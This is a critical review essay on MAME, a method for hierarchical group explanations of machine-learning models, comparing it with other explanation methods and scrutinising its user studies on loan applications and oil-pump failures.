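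Explanations resembled each other more within a box. Applicants inside shared on average 85% of their top five features with the applicant at the centre, compared with 77% for those outside. The difference is modest, and 25 points is a generous tolerance for a repayment probability.

Dhurandhar and colleagues cite MAME but test only LIME, SHAP and RISE, a method for images. Their procedure would not save queries for MAME, because checking one explanation takes up to ten rounds of 1,000 queries, while a MAME leaf takes ten queries. But a lender who shows applicants only four group explanations would have few enough to test how far each one holds, and could then tell an unusual applicant that none applies.

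### Picking a few explanations by how well they fit

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reports that as few as five local explanations can represent a model for many problems, despite SP-LIME's poor results. Like SP-LIME, its method selects from existing explanations, but it does so by fit. It applies every local explanation to every case and records the error. It then adds explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the most new cases within a tolerance or lowers the average error most. Coverage, the share of cases within the tolerance, is always at least 63% of the best possible for that number of explanations, and in the paper's experiments the results came close to the optimum.

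SP-LIME's weakness may therefore lie in how it chooses explanations, and a comparison with Seppäläinen and colleagues' method, which chooses them by fit, would be a harder test for MAME. Choosing by fit does not require a prior knowledge graph. It also assigns each case in the dataset to the chosen explanation with the lowest error for that case, so two applicants with similar predictions can go to different groups if open accounts affect those predictions in opposite directions.

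An explanation can match a model's prediction for a case and still be wrong about how a feature affects it. Suppose one explanation puts the repayment probability at 0.50 plus 0.03 per open account, and another at 0.74 minus 0.03 per account. For an applicant with four accounts, both give 0.62. If the model also predicts 0.62, both have zero error, although at most one can be right about the effect of a fifth account. MAME's R² also misses this kind of mistake. Its fitting procedure is less prone to it, because an explanation must also match the model's predictions for altered copies of the case.

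Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues do without the black box in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, a 2025 conference paper. Their method, GROUX, divides the data into groups and trains a simple linear classifier in each, so the model is itself the explanation. It mixes outcomes within every group because a classifier learns nothing from a group in which everybody repaid. MAME's default chain does nearly the reverse by joining cases with similar predictions. MAME can still estimate weights in such groups because the black box returns varying probabilities for the altered copies.

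Across 12 datasets, including HELOC, GROUX's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) rose from 0.78 with about three groups to 0.89 with about 58. A special encoding of the data, meant to bring cases with similar linear patterns together, made no real difference. As a model for a whole dataset, GROUX usually did worse than other interpretable models, although careful tuning could reverse that. These scores measure how well GROUX predicts real outcomes, so they are not comparable with MAME's R². Still, they suggest that using only three or four linear explanations may reduce accuracy considerably.

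### Disclosure and code

Faithful explanations have a drawback for the model's owner. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that a detailed tree may reveal too much about the model's internals. On the car data, MAME's explanations reproduce the forest's predictions with an R² of 0.93, so anyone who has them has a fairly good copy of the forest. The suggested remedies are to show only some levels, prune the tree, or limit how many explanations each user can request. All of these also restrict what an auditor can check, unless the owner gives auditors fuller access.

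Anyone running the missing comparisons would probably have to reimplement MAME. Ramamurthy and colleagues describe their Julia program and its settings, but they link only to code for preparing two of the datasets. Such gaps are common in this field. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the LIME variants they reviewed, and observe that many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. CohEx, GROUX and ExplainReduce, however, all come with code.

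## The two studies with people

Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested MAME with people, because an explanation can match a model closely and still be useless to the reader. They ran a loan study with 30 data scientists and an oil-pump study with an industry expert.

The loan study measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the person sees a case and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the output and predicts how it will change when the case changes. The loan study used only forward simulation, so it didn't test whether a loan officer could tell what the model would predict if an applicant closed two accounts. In an experiment with 340 participants, *Rules or Weights?*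 (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found lower accuracy on counterfactual tasks than on forward ones.

### Thirty data scientists and ten loan applications

The participants worked at three technology companies and were not experts in lending. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, and used MAME, SP-LIME and Two Step to summarise the forest. Each method divided the training applicants into four clusters with one explanation each. Ten randomly assigned participants used each method without knowing which one it was.

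According to the supplement, every participant saw a grid with a row for each cluster and a column for each key feature. An orange square meant the feature raised that cluster's predicted probability of repayment, and a blue square meant the feature lowered it. The number in each square was the cluster's average value for that feature. A chart beside the grid showed each cluster's average predicted probability of repayment, and bars below it showed each feature's overall importance.

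A table below these charts showed one applicant's 22 features. The participant chose the cluster that the applicant most resembled, then guessed the forest's predicted repayment probability in steps of 5 percentage points. Each participant did this for ten applicants from the held-out data, with the same charts throughout.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error | Correct clusters out of 10 |
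| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAME | 0.033 | 18 points | 7.5 |
| SP-LIME | 0.11 | 33 points | 2.9 |
| Two Step | 0.109 | 33 points | 0.7 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Tukey tests, which compare each pair of methods and allow for the number of comparisons, gave p = 0.002 for MAME's lower error against each rival and p < 0.0001 for its lead in choosing clusters. A joint test of the errors under all three methods gave F(2, 27) = 9.48. Ramamurthy and colleagues told the reviewers this meant p < 0.0001, but the correct value is about 0.0008, which is still clearly significant. The choice of method accounts for about 41% of the variation in participants' errors.

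The paper does not report how much the forest's predictions varied, so an error of 18 points is hard to judge. If the predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, someone who always answered 50% would have a mean squared error of 0.083, which is much higher than the MAME participants' error but lower than that of the other two groups. If the predictions had a standard deviation of only 18 points, however, someone who always gave the average would have matched the MAME participants.

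The SP-LIME and Two Step participants did badly under almost any assumption about the forest's predictions. Always answering 50% would produce an error as large as theirs only if the predictions were typically 33 points away from 50%, close to 17% or 83%. If the predictions were typically closer to 50%, these 20 people would have done better by ignoring the charts and answering 50% every time.

Random choice among four clusters gives 2.5 correct answers out of 10 on average, so the SP-LIME participants could have been guessing. The Two Step participants chose correctly in about 7 of 100 trials, and random guessers would do that badly only about three times in a million. Something in the display must have steered the Two Step participants towards the wrong clusters.

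The scoring rule may have contributed. According to the preprint, the correct cluster was the one whose feature contributions were closest to the applicant's. Participants saw the applicant's feature values but not the contributions, so the natural strategy was to compare those values with the cluster averages. This strategy probably led to the correct cluster most of the time with MAME, but it may have led to a wrong one with Two Step, so that a participant could match the values perfectly and still score close to zero.

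The table also used −7 as a code for having no delinquencies. On a scale of months since the last missed payment, this puts an applicant who has never missed a payment next to one who missed a payment this month. Participants could read an explanation of the code, but for all three methods, any cluster average that included it would have been hard to interpret.

### Why MAME's users did better

Two reviewers of the MAME paper did not understand why the method helped people so much. One also asked why participants had to guess an applicant's cluster, when MAME was supposed to tell them. Ramamurthy and colleagues replied that the guess tests whether the clusters are homogeneous and whether people can simulate the explanations. They attributed MAME's success to explanations that were selective and accurate, and to clusters whose members had similar values for the important features.

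Accuracy is the least convincing of these reasons, because SP-LIME scored better than MAME on this kind of model and data. The preprint, unlike the published version, plots R² against the number of explanations, and it calls the results for forests on HELOC "mixed". It also suggests that SP-LIME's selection may be enough when the model is a forest and all features are numerical, which was the case in the loan study.

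Small differences in an explanation's accuracy may not matter much to people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted stretches of a time series. The highlighting overlapped with the truly relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

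A simpler explanation is that MAME's participants could estimate the answer from the average predictions shown on screen, without using the feature weights. With MAME's default chain, which the loan study probably used, the four clusters are four bands of predicted repayment probability, and the screen showed the average prediction for each band. If each band were 25 points wide with predictions spread evenly, a participant who found the right band and repeated its average would typically be off by only 7 points.

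Two Step's clusters should also have been bands, since it uses the same links. But a participant who chose the wrong band and repeated its average could easily do worse than someone who always answered 50%. SP-LIME's clusters do not follow the order of the predictions, so their averages would have been less informative. On this account, MAME did better because its bands were easier to recognise from an applicant's features, which is useful but a smaller achievement than showing participants how the model weighs those features.

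Ramamurthy and colleagues infer from the low error that non-experts can "quickly understand how the model works". Correct predictions don't establish this, because some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The loan study could have tested whether the weights helped by showing a fourth group the same bands, average feature values and average predictions without the colours.

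### Comparisons the loan study lacks

No participant worked without an explanation, with only a global explanation, or with only local ones. The loan study therefore shows that MAME's four clusters were easier to use than two other sets of four, but not that group explanations are better than the alternatives MAME is supposed to improve on. Participants also saw only one level of the tree, so the claim that people benefit from starting with the general picture and working down was not tested.

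The lack of a group without explanations matters because a bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's output. Those who trained with an uninformative heat map did worse than those who trained without any explanation. MAME could have beaten SP-LIME and Two Step only because its explanations harmed people's performance less.

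Good explanations do not reliably help people either. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Some saw feature-importance scores, some saw changes to the house that would alter the prediction, and a control group saw only the prediction. Showing ranges of such changes helped people estimate the true price, but feature-importance scores made no significant difference. When participants later had to predict the model's output for new houses without help, none of the explanation groups did significantly better than the control group.

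The closest test of group explanations against explanations of single cases is *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023), whose peer-reviewed version is *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different prediction, and a group counterfactual gives one such change for several similar cases. Some of the 207 participants trained with single counterfactuals and others with group counterfactuals, with or without a hint. Group counterfactuals brought "modest but definite improvements" in people's understanding of the system. This is some evidence that people can learn more from an explanation that covers several cases, although these explanations were not lists of weights and the experiment did not test global explanations.

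No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared all three kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with AI advice. When the advice was correct, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46% compared with what they call model-centric ones. In the loan task, however, the model-centric explanation was an Anchor, a rule that also explains a single prediction, so the result partly reflects a difference between weights and rules.

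Evidence on adding global explanations to local ones is also mixed, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Adding them improved understanding in some experiments but only increased the workload in others. The favourable results came from tasks such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend, where users want to know how each variable affects the outcome. Judging loans is a similar task, so a global explanation would have been a strong alternative to MAME's four explanations.

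*HiBRIDGE* (2026) compared hierarchical and flat explanations of how a robot manages a conversation. Participants chose the hierarchical ones significantly more often when they saw both side by side, but neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do next. The levels in these explanations were within a single decision, whereas MAME's are groups of cases, so the result is only suggestive for MAME.

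### An expert looks at oil pumps

The oil-pump study used four years of sensor readings from 2,500 wells, including pump speed, torque, casing pressure, production and efficiency. Engineers had sorted the failures into three categories: "Worn" for ageing pumps, "Reservoir" for physical defects and "Pump Fit" for sand in the pump. The last two definitions look swapped, but both the preprint and the published paper give them this way. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a seven-layer neural network on 75% of the 5,000 instances to predict the probability of a Reservoir failure, the hardest category to identify. They do not report the network's accuracy.

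In the first run, MAME used the default chain to build a tree of 426 levels. Ramamurthy and colleagues chose level 380, which had four clusters, because the expert had said the data contained four prominent groups of manufacturers. The expert found two of the clusters meaningful. Both consisted mainly of progressive cavity pumps, which move oil with a helical rotor. One contained pumps from two manufacturers known for better production, and the other contained pumps from more mediocre manufacturers. This agreed with experience in the field and increased the expert's trust in the model.

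This is the more informative part of the oil-pump study, because nobody had given MAME links based on manufacturer. But a reviewer asked whether the manufacturer was one of the model's input features, and the published version doesn't include an answer. If it was, a split by manufacturer would be less surprising. The default chain could also explain the split. If better pumps fail less often, sorting pumps by predicted risk would partly separate the manufacturers, even without any explanations. Ramamurthy and colleagues don't report the expert's view of the other two clusters or Two Step's results from the same run.

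### Groups that the expert supplied

For another run, the expert specified which pumps should have similar explanations. Ramamurthy and colleagues turned this into 2,155 links between pumps from the same group of manufacturers and gave them to both MAME and Two Step. If the tree covered all 3,750 training instances, these links cannot have been the whole graph, because connecting that many instances takes at least 3,749 links. With only 2,155, at least 1,595 separate clusters would remain however strong the fusion penalty became. Ramamurthy and colleagues probably added the expert's links to the default chain or used fewer instances, but they do not say which.

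Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues again picked the level with four clusters. According to the main text of the published paper, the expert found that all four MAME clusters were "completely homogeneous" and that Two Step's clusters were mixed. But the preprint says only MAME's two bigger clusters were homogeneous, while the other two were small and held a mix of pumps. The published paper's supplement also says the expert was interested in two "bigger homogeneous clusters". The researchers may have rerun the analysis between versions, but they do not explain the change.

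The expert interpreted one of the two bigger clusters as non-producing pumps, which operators often run to failure at high speed and pressure, and the other as producing pumps, which last longer when they run with lower torque and slightly below maximum efficiency. Both interpretations agreed with the explanations. But an expert can often find a plausible reason for a short list of weights, and each leaf here had only three. Including some explanations with the signs reversed would have shown how easily the expert might accept a wrong one.

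The expert recognized the clusters, but this is weak evidence about the neural network, because the expert had supplied the grouping and a strong enough fusion penalty puts linked pumps together even when the network treats them differently. The run shows that MAME can reproduce an expert's grouping, apparently better than Two Step did. Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the difference to MAME's checks against the network, but they report no fidelity scores for either set of clusters, so Two Step's mixed clusters could have matched the network just as well.

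The expert's increased trust is not conclusive either, since Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which even wrong explanations raised trust. A better test would be to shuffle the manufacturer labels, build the links from the false groups and run MAME again. If the false groups separated just as cleanly and their explanations matched the network just as closely, the original clusters would be no evidence of how the network treats different manufacturers.
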